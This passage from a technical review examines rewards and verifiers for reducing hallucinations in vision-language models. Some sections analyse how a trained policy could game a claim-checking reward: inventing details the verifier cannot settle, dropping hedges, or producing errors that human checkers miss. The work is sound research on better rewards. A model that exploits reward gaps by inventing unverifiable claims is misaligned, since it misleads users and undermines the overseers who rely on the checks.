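| Verifier-guided, 90% | 19.1% | 4.4% | 50.8% | 0.1 |
| Verifier-guided, 70% | 8.2% | 2.8% | 38.2% | 4.0 |
| Phase-wise self-reward | 20.1% | 3.9% | 48.2% | 1.2 |

At the 90% setting, verifier-guided decoding lowered the share of hallucinated objects by 43.6% and kept 99.6% of the original coverage. Coverage can stay above 90% because, after a wrong rejection, the model continues without the blocked word and may name another object that is really there. RLAIF-V removed more hallucinations at almost the same coverage, so training still seems worthwhile on this model. It also adds no time to writing an answer, while verifier-guided decoding takes about 1.6 times as long.

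The result for coverage doesn't carry over to every model. On Qwen2-VL-7B, the same 90% setting lowered the share of hallucinated objects from 7.4% to 1.9%, but coverage fell from 68.4% to 55.6%, so the answers lost almost a fifth of their correct objects. The average length of the model's captions for COCO photos barely changed, from 86.4 to 86.1 words, which suggests that length is a poor substitute for measuring coverage.

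The gains also shrink outside the usual benchmarks. Yang and colleagues fitted the classifier on CHAIR's labels for COCO photos, then applied it unchanged to 4,500 images from NoCaps. They scored the captions with Open Images labels, which include objects that annotators had confirmed were absent. The share of captions that mentioned such an object fell only from 8.90% to 7.89%, a reduction of 11%. These captions averaged 12 words and contained fewer errors to begin with, so the new vocabulary alone can't explain the smaller gain.

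In the same test, OWL, another decoding method, had a lower error rate than verifier-guided decoding at the 90% setting, but it left 174 captions completely empty, and an empty caption gets a perfect score.

Decoding methods can also reduce hallucinations without losing coverage. Zhang and colleagues list one, MRGD, which raised LLaVA-1.5's coverage to 62.5% and reduced the share of responses with a hallucination to 21.9%.

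### Baselines that don't match

Small differences between papers mean little, because results vary even for the same model before it is trained on these rewards. On Object HalBench, LLaVA-1.5-7B hallucinated in 54.5% of responses according to Yu and colleagues, 47.4% according to Compagnoni and colleagues, and 46.3% according to Zhang and colleagues. Phase-wise self-reward's 10.1% on this benchmark is therefore no real improvement over RLAIF-V's 10.5%.

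Some baselines may also belong to the wrong model. Zhang and colleagues report that LLaVA-1.5-7B hallucinates in 76% of its MMHal-Bench answers and scores 1.55 overall. Jing and Du give the same two numbers for the original LLaVA 7B. Yu and colleagues measured 63.5% and 1.86 for LLaVA-1.5. If theirs is the right baseline, phase-wise self-reward lowered the hallucination rate to 49% from 63.5%, a drop of 14.5 points rather than 27.

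### Older models and few human judges

Most of this evidence comes from LLaVA-1.5-7B, a 2023 model that hallucinates an object in about half of its detailed descriptions. Even the two decoding papers from 2026 use it for their main results. Such a model has more errors for a reward to correct than one that rarely hallucinates.

Among the newer models in these studies, LLaVA-MORE lost general ability after CHAIR-DPO, and Qwen2-VL lost much more coverage than LLaVA-1.5 under verifier-guided decoding. These results mean that LLaVA-1.5 is a poor guide to side effects in other models, although two cases with different methods don't establish a trend. Current models also make fewer errors, so a larger share of a verifier's rejections will be wrong.

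Human evaluation is the other weak point. The main results for CHAIR-DPO and FGAIF come entirely from automatic metrics. Yu and colleagues had people label the trained models' answers, but only 146 per model, and only for whether each answer contained a hallucination. That is enough to establish that the share of answers with hallucinations fell from 67.1% to 44.5%, but not enough to detect the smaller improvements that are likely on a current model. To have the usual 80% chance of detecting a fall from 20% to 15%, people would need to label about 900 answers from each version of the model.

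## Which claims these checks cannot verify

A reward corrects only the errors that its check can detect, and none of these checks covers everything an answer can claim. A check can fail for three different reasons:

- The evidence lacks the fact. The object list for the example photo contains no colours, so it can't settle whether the sweater is red.
- The verifier can't judge the claim. The photo shows two cups, but the verifier counts three.
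- The image doesn't settle the claim. The photo shows a woman at a laptop, and nothing in it shows whether she has a deadline.

Better annotations would settle the sweater's colour, and a better verifier would count the cups correctly. Neither would settle the deadline.

COCO's object list is enough to check the claim about the dog, but not the claims about the sweater's colour, the map or the deadline. The table covers other types of claim. "Boxes" are the names and locations that annotators or a detector with a fixed vocabulary record for each object.

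| Claim | Object names | Boxes | Written description | Vision-language verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Listed object ("a laptop") | yes | yes | if mentioned | usually |
| Unlisted object ("a framed map") | no | no | if mentioned | usually |
| Attribute ("a red sweater") | no | no | if mentioned | usually |
| Count ("two cups") | no | if each cup has one box | if mentioned | less reliably |
| Spatial relation ("a laptop on the table") | no | partly | if mentioned | depends on the model |
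| Action ("she is sitting") | no | no | if mentioned | if a still image shows it |
| Text in the image | no | no | if transcribed | if legible |
| Absence ("there is no dog") | if annotators looked for dogs | if annotators or the detector looked for dogs | if complete | usually |
| Identity (the woman's name) | no | no | if the writer knew it | rarely |
| Outside knowledge (the age of the map's projection) | no | no | rarely | only from memory |
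| Intention or emotion ("she wants to finish tonight") | no | no | the writer's reading | a guess |
| Cause or prediction ("she will be late") | no | no | the writer's reading | a guess |
| Reasoning step ("two cups, so she has company") | no | no | the premise | the premise, sometimes the inference |
| Omission (the chair) | listed objects | listed objects and their number | whatever it mentions | only if asked what is missing |

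### Facts missing from the evidence

Some of these gaps are easy to narrow. If CHAIR-DPO kept its detector's bounding boxes, it could also check whether there are two cups and whether the laptop is to their left.

Counting boxes gives the right number of objects only if each object has exactly one box. In *GroundCount*, Chen, Shao and colleagues (2026) add detector output to a vision-language model's prompt. In their example, a COCO photo of five young skateboarders, the detector's list includes all five people but only one skateboard, because two others had low confidence scores. A policy that correctly mentioned three skateboards would lose reward if its answer were checked against this list.

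Boxes also give little information about depth and contact. A laptop's box overlaps a table's box whether the laptop is on the table or someone is holding it in front of the table. Actions are even harder to verify, because even a perfect record of a still photo may show a hand on a cup without showing whether someone is picking it up or putting it down.

A check can confirm that something is absent only if its evidence is complete. If an object detector finds no dog in a photo, there may be no dog, or the detector may have missed it. Human descriptions rarely mention what isn't in a photo. A vision-language model can check the photo directly, but if it tends to answer "yes" to "Is there a dog?", it will sometimes reject a true claim that there is none.

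### Facts the verifier misjudges

Vision-language models check some types of claims much better than others. Chen and colleagues tested five open models with up to 4 billion parameters on yes-or-no questions from a benchmark called PhD. In one setting, the models received only the image and the question. In another, they also received a false description of the image. The table shows the models' average accuracy.

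| Questions about | Image only | With a false description |
|---|---|---|
| Attributes | 85.6% | 60.5% |
| Objects | 84.8% | 76.6% |
| Positions | 78.2% | 56.0% |
| Counts | 69.8% | 44.8% |
| Sentiment | 67.6% | 50.2% |

Counting was about 15 points behind objects and attributes. The second column matters for rewards because some verifiers receive the policy's other claims, which may be false, along with the one they are checking. Molmo2-4B's accuracy of 15.1% pulls down the average for attributes, but the average for the other four models still fell to 71.9%. Sentiment may have scored low for another reason, since a photo often doesn't show clearly what someone feels. Chen and colleagues call these questions relatively subjective.

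Larger models can also fail badly on spatial relations. *RECAP* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) gave three models true and false statements about where objects are. Qwen3-VL-8B accepted between 21.8% and 27.4% of the false ones, depending on the benchmark, while InternVL3.5-8B and LLaVA-1.5-7B accepted between 67.2% and 86.3%. If either of the latter two were the verifier, it would accept most false spatial claims, and the policy would not be penalized for writing them.

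This casts some doubt on FGAIF's relation rewards, which come from LLaVA-1.5's verdicts. Yu and colleagues report that FGAIF used the 13B version, which may be better than the 7B version Liu and colleagues tested.

Models are much more likely to verify a task about text in an image when they have been told to check. *Beyond Blind Compliance* (2026) measures how often they do this instead of simply carrying out the task. GPT-5 verified the task in 14% to 18% of cases without assistance, depending on the kind of image, and in 77% to 90% with it. Claude 4.5 Sonnet did so in 41% to 57% of cases without assistance and 82% to 88% with it. A claim checker is always told to check, so the assisted rates are closer to its situation. Both models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

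Mistakes about text also seem to be common. In *A Matched-Budget Audit Framework for Recaptioned Image-Text Supervision Distributions* (2026), seven volunteers compared claims from four sets of captions with the images. Across all four sets, 15 of 27 judgements about text were that the image supported the claim, compared with 18 of 25 for counts and 19 of 26 for relations. The samples are tiny and the four sets contributed very unequal numbers of claims, but the results give no reason to think that a reward can safely ignore text.

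### Facts the image doesn't settle

The claim about the deadline is one of many about what people intend, feel, know or will do next. The woman may instead be writing to a friend. A stronger vision-language model can guess better, but it can't verify the guess if the image doesn't contain the evidence.

These checks also cannot verify many claims about causes. *Claim-Level Rubric Rewards for Video Caption Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a cartoon in which impact lines appear around a sack. The untrained model wrote that water was spraying out and that SpongeBob was being drenched. After training with the paper's reward, the model replaced these invented causes with details that a verifier could check: the sack on the floor and a character reaching for it.

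A written description can hide this problem by presenting a guess as evidence. One of RefoMB's reference descriptions is for a photo of a man and a woman crossing a street with a child between them. It calls the three a family and the adults the child's father and mother. That is the most likely reading, but the adults could be an aunt and uncle. A text-only judge with this description would accept "parents" and probably mark "aunt and uncle" as a hallucination, although the photo doesn't show which is correct. One of the prompts that Yu and colleagues used for the first drafts of these descriptions asked GPT-4V to speculate about causes and consequences.

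Other claims need a source outside the image. The photo may show that the framed map uses the Mercator projection, but not that the projection dates from 1569. A reference book could confirm the date, while a vision-language verifier would have to rely on what it learned in training. In *Beyond Blind Compliance*, Doubao-1.5-Vision-Pro reached an assisted verification rate of 94.75% on the visual part of the test but only 59% on the factual part.

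These checks can verify only part of a reasoning step. "There are two cups, so she has company" contains a premise that the photo supports and an inference that doesn't follow, since both cups could be hers. If the splitter extracts only "There are two cups", the argument gets a perfect score. If it also extracts "She has company", the verifier judges the conclusion without the reason for it. To check the inference, the verifier needs to see both parts together.

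Checking an answer's claims cannot detect omissions, because an omission produces no claim to check. The example answer never mentions the chair, and verifying the claims it does make cannot reveal that. Several recent rewards therefore measure completeness separately. *VCap* gives a caption one score for correctness and another for completeness. *CCCaption* (2026) also rewards both, and reports that CapRL 3B, a captioning model trained without a correctness reward, hallucinated slightly more than its base model, with a drop of 0.86 points (1.27%) on the paper's measure.

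Completeness needs a standard, though. If a reference caption also leaves out the chair, a comparison with it won't reveal the omission.

### How a reward treats an undecided claim

Suppose a program checks eleven claims about the example against COCO's list: the ten from the earlier split, plus the claim that the woman has a deadline. The list supports three claims (that there is a woman, a table and a laptop) and contradicts two (that there is a dog and that it is sleeping under the table). The list can't settle the other six: that the woman is wearing a sweater, that it is red, that she is sitting at the table, that there are two cups, that a map hangs on the wall, and that she has a deadline.

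| Treatment of undecided claims | Rejected claims | Share rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Skip them | 2 of 5 | 40% |
| Accept them | 2 of 11 | 18% |
| Reject them | 8 of 11 | 73% |

The most common approach is to skip claims that cannot be verified. FaithScore leaves out analytical sentences, and VCap's correctness score penalizes a claim only if it conflicts with the reference caption and the image confirms the conflict. *GPIC* (2026), which presents a large collection of captioned images, scores a model's captions against human ones. If the human caption mentions no text, the text score is "not applicable", so a model can invent the words on a sign without losing points.

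A policy trained this way could add "She lives alone" to the example without lowering its reward. Under RLAIF-V's rejection count, replacing a checkable claim with such a guess would even raise the expected reward, because each claim lowers it by that claim's probability of rejection.

Accepting undecided claims has the same effect when the reward counts rejected claims, since both rules give −2 in the example. It is worse when the reward uses the share of claims rejected, because every invented claim that is accepted lowers that share.

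Rejecting the undecided claims removes the incentive to invent details, but when the evidence is this thin, it also penalizes many true claims. Of the six undecided claims, four are true, one is false and one is unsupported. The policy would lose reward for mentioning the sweater, the sitting, the two cups and the map, and would learn to name only listed objects.

The same rule is much less harmful if the verifier can see the image. It could then settle all the undecided claims except the one about the deadline, and rejecting what remains would mostly remove guesses. *IntroConformal* gives its annotator the image and a prompt to label a claim false if it is incorrect, hallucinated or "not visually verifiable". This suits a request for a description. But if a user asks what the woman might be working on, they want a sensible guess, and the reward shouldn't treat it as an error.

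A fixed penalty for undecided claims is a possible compromise. If the penalty is 1 for a rejected claim and κ for an undecided one, the policy gains on average by replacing a checkable claim with an undecided one whenever κ is less than p, the probability that the checkable claim is rejected. If a fifth of a policy's checkable claims are rejected, κ would have to be about 0.2 to remove the average incentive. But when the evidence doesn't cover a detail, the penalty would still be the same whether the detail is true or invented.

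*Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies a similar idea to whole answers. Its judge can give a middle grade, "partially grounded", when the image supports some claims and others are generic or unverifiable. The grade doesn't identify which claims the image supports, so the policy can't learn from it directly that the deadline was the problem.

The reward in *Claim-Level Rubric Rewards for Video Caption Reinforcement Learning* gives no credit for unsupported claims and limited credit for details that the video supports but the reference caption leaves out. In the example, the map could get credit, but the deadline could not. The limit also reduces the incentive to pad captions with extra details.

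### Penalties for hedging

Hedged wording complicates all of these rules. *ClaimDiff-RL* treats phrases such as "possibly" and "A or B" as a way to avoid errors without saying anything definite. Its judge marks hedging as an error when the image is clear. The reward R then gets a further reduction:

R · exp( −c · max(0, n_amb − n_free) )

Here n_amb is the number of ambiguous phrases, n_free is an allowance that depends on the caption's length, and c sets the strength of the penalty. With c = 0.2, a caption with three more ambiguous phrases than its allowance would keep 55% of its reward.

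The hedging penalty should help when a policy writes "possibly a laptop" about an obvious laptop. But it counts hedging phrases whether or not the uncertainty is justified, so for the deadline it could do the same harm as a reward model that scores confident wording higher. A policy that has used up its allowance of hedges gains reward by deleting "probably" and keeping the deadline. The allowance reduces this risk for occasional hedges. Applying the penalty only to claims that the image settles would remove the risk, provided the judge can identify those claims.

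### Abstaining needs good confidence estimates

A verifier could also accept the claims it rates as very likely true, reject those it rates as very likely false, and abstain on the rest. This requires calibration, meaning that about 80% of the claims it gives an 80% chance of being true are true. At minimum, its wrong verdicts should have lower confidence than its right ones.

Liu and colleagues found that models vary widely in how well low confidence identifies false spatial relations they have accepted. They measured this as an AUROC, where 50 is equivalent to guessing. LLaVA-1.5-7B scored 52.3 and 51.1 on the two main benchmarks, so discarding its least confident verdicts would hardly help. Qwen3-VL-8B scored 69.6 and 68.8.

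Their method, RECAP, also queries the model about the opposite relation and, in the simplest case, compares the two results much as the balanced questions about the sweater do. But it uses the difference to decide when to abstain and leaves the verdict unchanged. If the model assigns similar confidence to the laptop being to the left of the cups and to the right of them, RECAP treats the verdict as risky. Liu and colleagues used separate labelled examples to set the threshold for abstaining so that RECAP would withhold about a fifth of the verdicts.

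This raised LLaVA-1.5's AUROC to 77.1 on photos from the VSR benchmark and 90.9 on What'sUp, which uses controlled arrangements of objects. But on VSR, LLaVA-1.5 still accepted 54.6% of the false statements it didn't abstain on, compared with 72.5% when it abstained by confidence alone. For Qwen3-VL-8B, the rate fell from 16.8% to 14.8%. Abstention can make a decent verifier somewhat safer, but a verifier that accepts most false relations remains unreliable even with it.

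RECAP also needs relations with a clear opposite. Of the 2,195 statements in VSR's test set, 946 use relations that RECAP doesn't cover, and for those Liu and colleagues fall back on ordinary confidence. Even among the covered relations, "behind" is difficult because it depends on the viewpoint.

Training creates two further problems. The policy's claims change during training, so a threshold set on its early answers may no longer fit. And if claims are skipped when the verifier abstains, the policy can still gain by shifting towards such claims.

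With calibrated probabilities, a reward wouldn't have to skip anything. It could weight the bonus λ for a true claim and the cost of 1 for a false one by c, the verifier's probability that the claim is true:

λc − (1 − c)

With λ = 0.25, the penalty for claiming a deadline that has a 30% chance of being real would be 0.625. But developers can check calibration only on claims whose truth they know, and someone would have to ask the woman whether the deadline is real.

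### RefoMB results by task

If a reward mostly checks visible facts, training might improve description but not reasoning. RefoMB provides a limited test of this because it reports results for eight kinds of task. The table shows how often each model beat GPT-4V on hallucinations in the test split, before and after RLAIF-V training.

| Task | Questions | LLaVA-1.5 7B | OmniLMM 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
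| Fine-grained perception | 61 | 50.0% → 59.8% | 54.1% → 65.6% |
| Coarse perception | 50 | 31.0% → 46.0% | 56.0% → 55.0% |
| Creative generation | 33 | 22.7% → 39.4% | 43.9% → 54.0% |
| Reading text | 28 | 33.9% → 37.5% | 33.9% → 32.1% |
| Relation reasoning | 38 | 36.8% → 39.5% | 35.5% → 56.6% |
| Attribute reasoning | 32 | 42.2% → 35.9% | 48.4% → 55.7% |
| Logical reasoning | 8 | 12.5% → 31.3% | 6.3% → 29.2% |
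| Time-series reasoning | 11 | 40.9% → 36.4% | 36.4% → 63.6% |

LLaVA-1.5's results at first seem to fit the expected pattern. Its score for fine-grained perception, which covers objects and their colours, materials and shapes, rose by almost ten points. Its scores fell for attribute reasoning, which includes inferring a person's identity or an object's function, and for time-series reasoning, which includes predicting what happens next.

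But both falls are small in absolute terms. The percentages are consistent with counting a tie as half a win, in which case attribute reasoning fell from 13.5 wins to 11.5 out of 32, and time-series reasoning from 4.5 to 4 out of 11. One question changing from a tie to a loss would explain the time-series fall. On the benchmark's smaller development split, attribute reasoning rose from 29.2% to 38.5%. In the 12B model, both kinds of reasoning improved on the test split.

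Other tasks don't fit the pattern either. RLAIF-V's splitter is supposed to leave out opinions, yet LLaVA-1.5 improved by at least 15 points on creative generation and on coarse perception, which includes a picture's style and atmosphere. The results therefore don't show that training on visible facts damages reasoning.

They also measure the trained policy, not its verifier, so a higher win rate on relation reasoning doesn't mean that LLaVA-NeXT judged relations correctly. RefoMB's own judge rejects undecided claims, because its prompt states that the description covers everything in the picture and defines information missing from it as a hallucination. The prompt makes an exception for creative tasks but not for predictions, so a reasonable prediction could count as an error because the description doesn't contain it.

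### Richer annotations and specialist tools

More detailed annotations would settle many of the claims that an object list leaves open. *Beyond Seeing* (2026) gives a judge the region information from Visual Genome, a dataset in which people described many separate parts of each photo. The judge marks hallucinated objects, attributes and relations and rates the severity of each. Region descriptions could include the blue sweater and the map, but they would omit anything that nobody described and wouldn't settle the claim about the deadline. For answers that involve complex reasoning, the prompt limits the judge to marking three hallucinated sentences, so further errors in a long answer go unmarked.

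CLEVR's computer-generated scenes come closest to complete evidence. According to *VLM-UQBench*, their records include every object's colour, size, material, shape and position. These records are enough to check a claim about a count or an attribute without any model. But CLEVR contains only simple shapes, so a policy can't learn from it how to describe people, actions or signs.

Specialist tools can help with ordinary photos. *RelCheck* (2026) describes a pipeline that sends questions about which objects are present and how many there are to the detector GroundingDINO, and questions about colour, state and position in the background to a multimodal language model. Questions about signs could similarly go to a text-recognition program.

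In the *GroundCount* tests, adding a detector's output to the prompt raised counting accuracy by 6.2 to 7.5 percentage points in four of five models and lowered it in the fifth. The best accuracy was still only 81.3%. A reward could skip the language model and compare the policy's count directly with the detector's, but it would then repeat the detector's errors, such as the missed skateboards.

Developers can also choose checkable claims in advance. For *More Thought, Less Accuracy?* (2025), a model generated labeled visual claims before training, and human auditors found that 99.3% of the claims were answerable and 96.8% of the labels were correct. This almost eliminates undecided claims, but only because the policy doesn't choose the claims itself. When it describes a photo freely, it can still invent a detail, such as a deadline, that no prepared claim covers.

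### Errors that people miss

Human checks seem like the natural fallback for claims a program can't verify. *More Powerful, Less Verifiable?* (Pang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) measured how well people do these checks and whether training changes that. Its dataset, ITHV, contains 2,728 items based on images from AMBER and RealWorldQA, including yes-or-no questions, multiple-choice questions, short answers and corrections.

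Sixty-five volunteers judged whether texts matched images. Five people judged each item, with a limit of 20 seconds. A hallucination counted as obvious if at least four of the five caught it. It counted as elusive if at most two caught it, or if three did and the median response took more than 12 seconds. This gave 1,114 obvious and 715 elusive items. The other 899 items contain no hallucination and discourage a model from rejecting everything.

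People may notice one error in a description of a photo and miss another. In one photo, 80% of the volunteers noticed that a cloudy sky had been described as cloudless, but only 20% noticed that a boat had been wrongly described as wooden. In another, everyone rejected a toy gun that wasn't there, but only 40% noticed that a "blue candy" was a pacifier. Obvious and elusive errors had very similar mixes of claim types, so the type alone isn't enough to predict whether people will catch an error.

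The wooden boat also shows that the three reasons for failure are hard to separate. Pang and colleagues treat "wooden" as a hallucination but note that the boat's material is difficult to determine from the image. Some of the volunteers' apparent misses may therefore be reasonable judgments.

Each item also has only five judgements. If people would catch an error 60% of the time in the long run, there is a 34% chance that at least four of five catch it, which labels it obvious, and a 32% chance that at most two do, which labels it elusive. The two groups are therefore more useful for averages than for individual items.

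Pang and colleagues then trained three models with DAPO, a method related to GRPO that leaves out questions on which all the sampled answers are right or all are wrong. They compared it with their own version, DAPO-V, which uses the reward

R = C − μ(1 − a)(1 − C)

C is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and a is the share of volunteers who judged the item correctly. The weight μ rises during training when the average penalty exceeds a set budget and falls when the average is below the budget. With μ = 0.5, a wrong answer about the boat's material lowers the reward by 0.4, and one about the sky lowers it by 0.1. The table shows accuracy on elusive items.

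| Model | Before training | DAPO | DAPO-V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 27.9% | 44.5% | 54.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 37.9% | 58.9% | 64.7% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B | 32.7% | 56.8% | 65.1% |

DAPO-V beat DAPO by at most 1.4 points on obvious items, so the extra weight had its effect where Pang and colleagues intended.

They also had LLaVA-OneVision describe images before training, after DAPO and after DAPO-V. Ten people judged 100 hallucinated sentences from each version without knowing which version had written them. They caught 70.0% of the untrained model's errors, 60.0% after DAPO and 77.2% after DAPO-V. Ordinary DAPO seems to have left errors that were harder to notice, which would fit the ITHV results, where it removed 58% of this model's mistakes on obvious items but only 36% on elusive ones.

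These results come from one model, and the prompt told it to make bold inferences about blurry or hidden details, which produces more guesses than an ordinary request. The researchers also found the hallucinated sentences by inspecting the descriptions, so any errors they missed never reached the participants. The detection rates don't show how many hallucinations each version wrote.

DAPO-V doesn't solve the problem of undecided claims, because its reward compares each answer with a reference that people have already reviewed. ITHV measures what people find hard to verify, which may differ from what a detector or a vision-language model finds hard. Human difficulty still matters, because developers often test verifiers against human labels. If four out of five people miss an error, a majority vote of three independent annotators will miss it about 90% of the time. The error then enters the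 test data as a true claim, and a verifier that catches it is marked wrong. Annotators given more than 20 seconds should do better, and developers could measure how much by checking a sample of their labels against close-up photos or other records.
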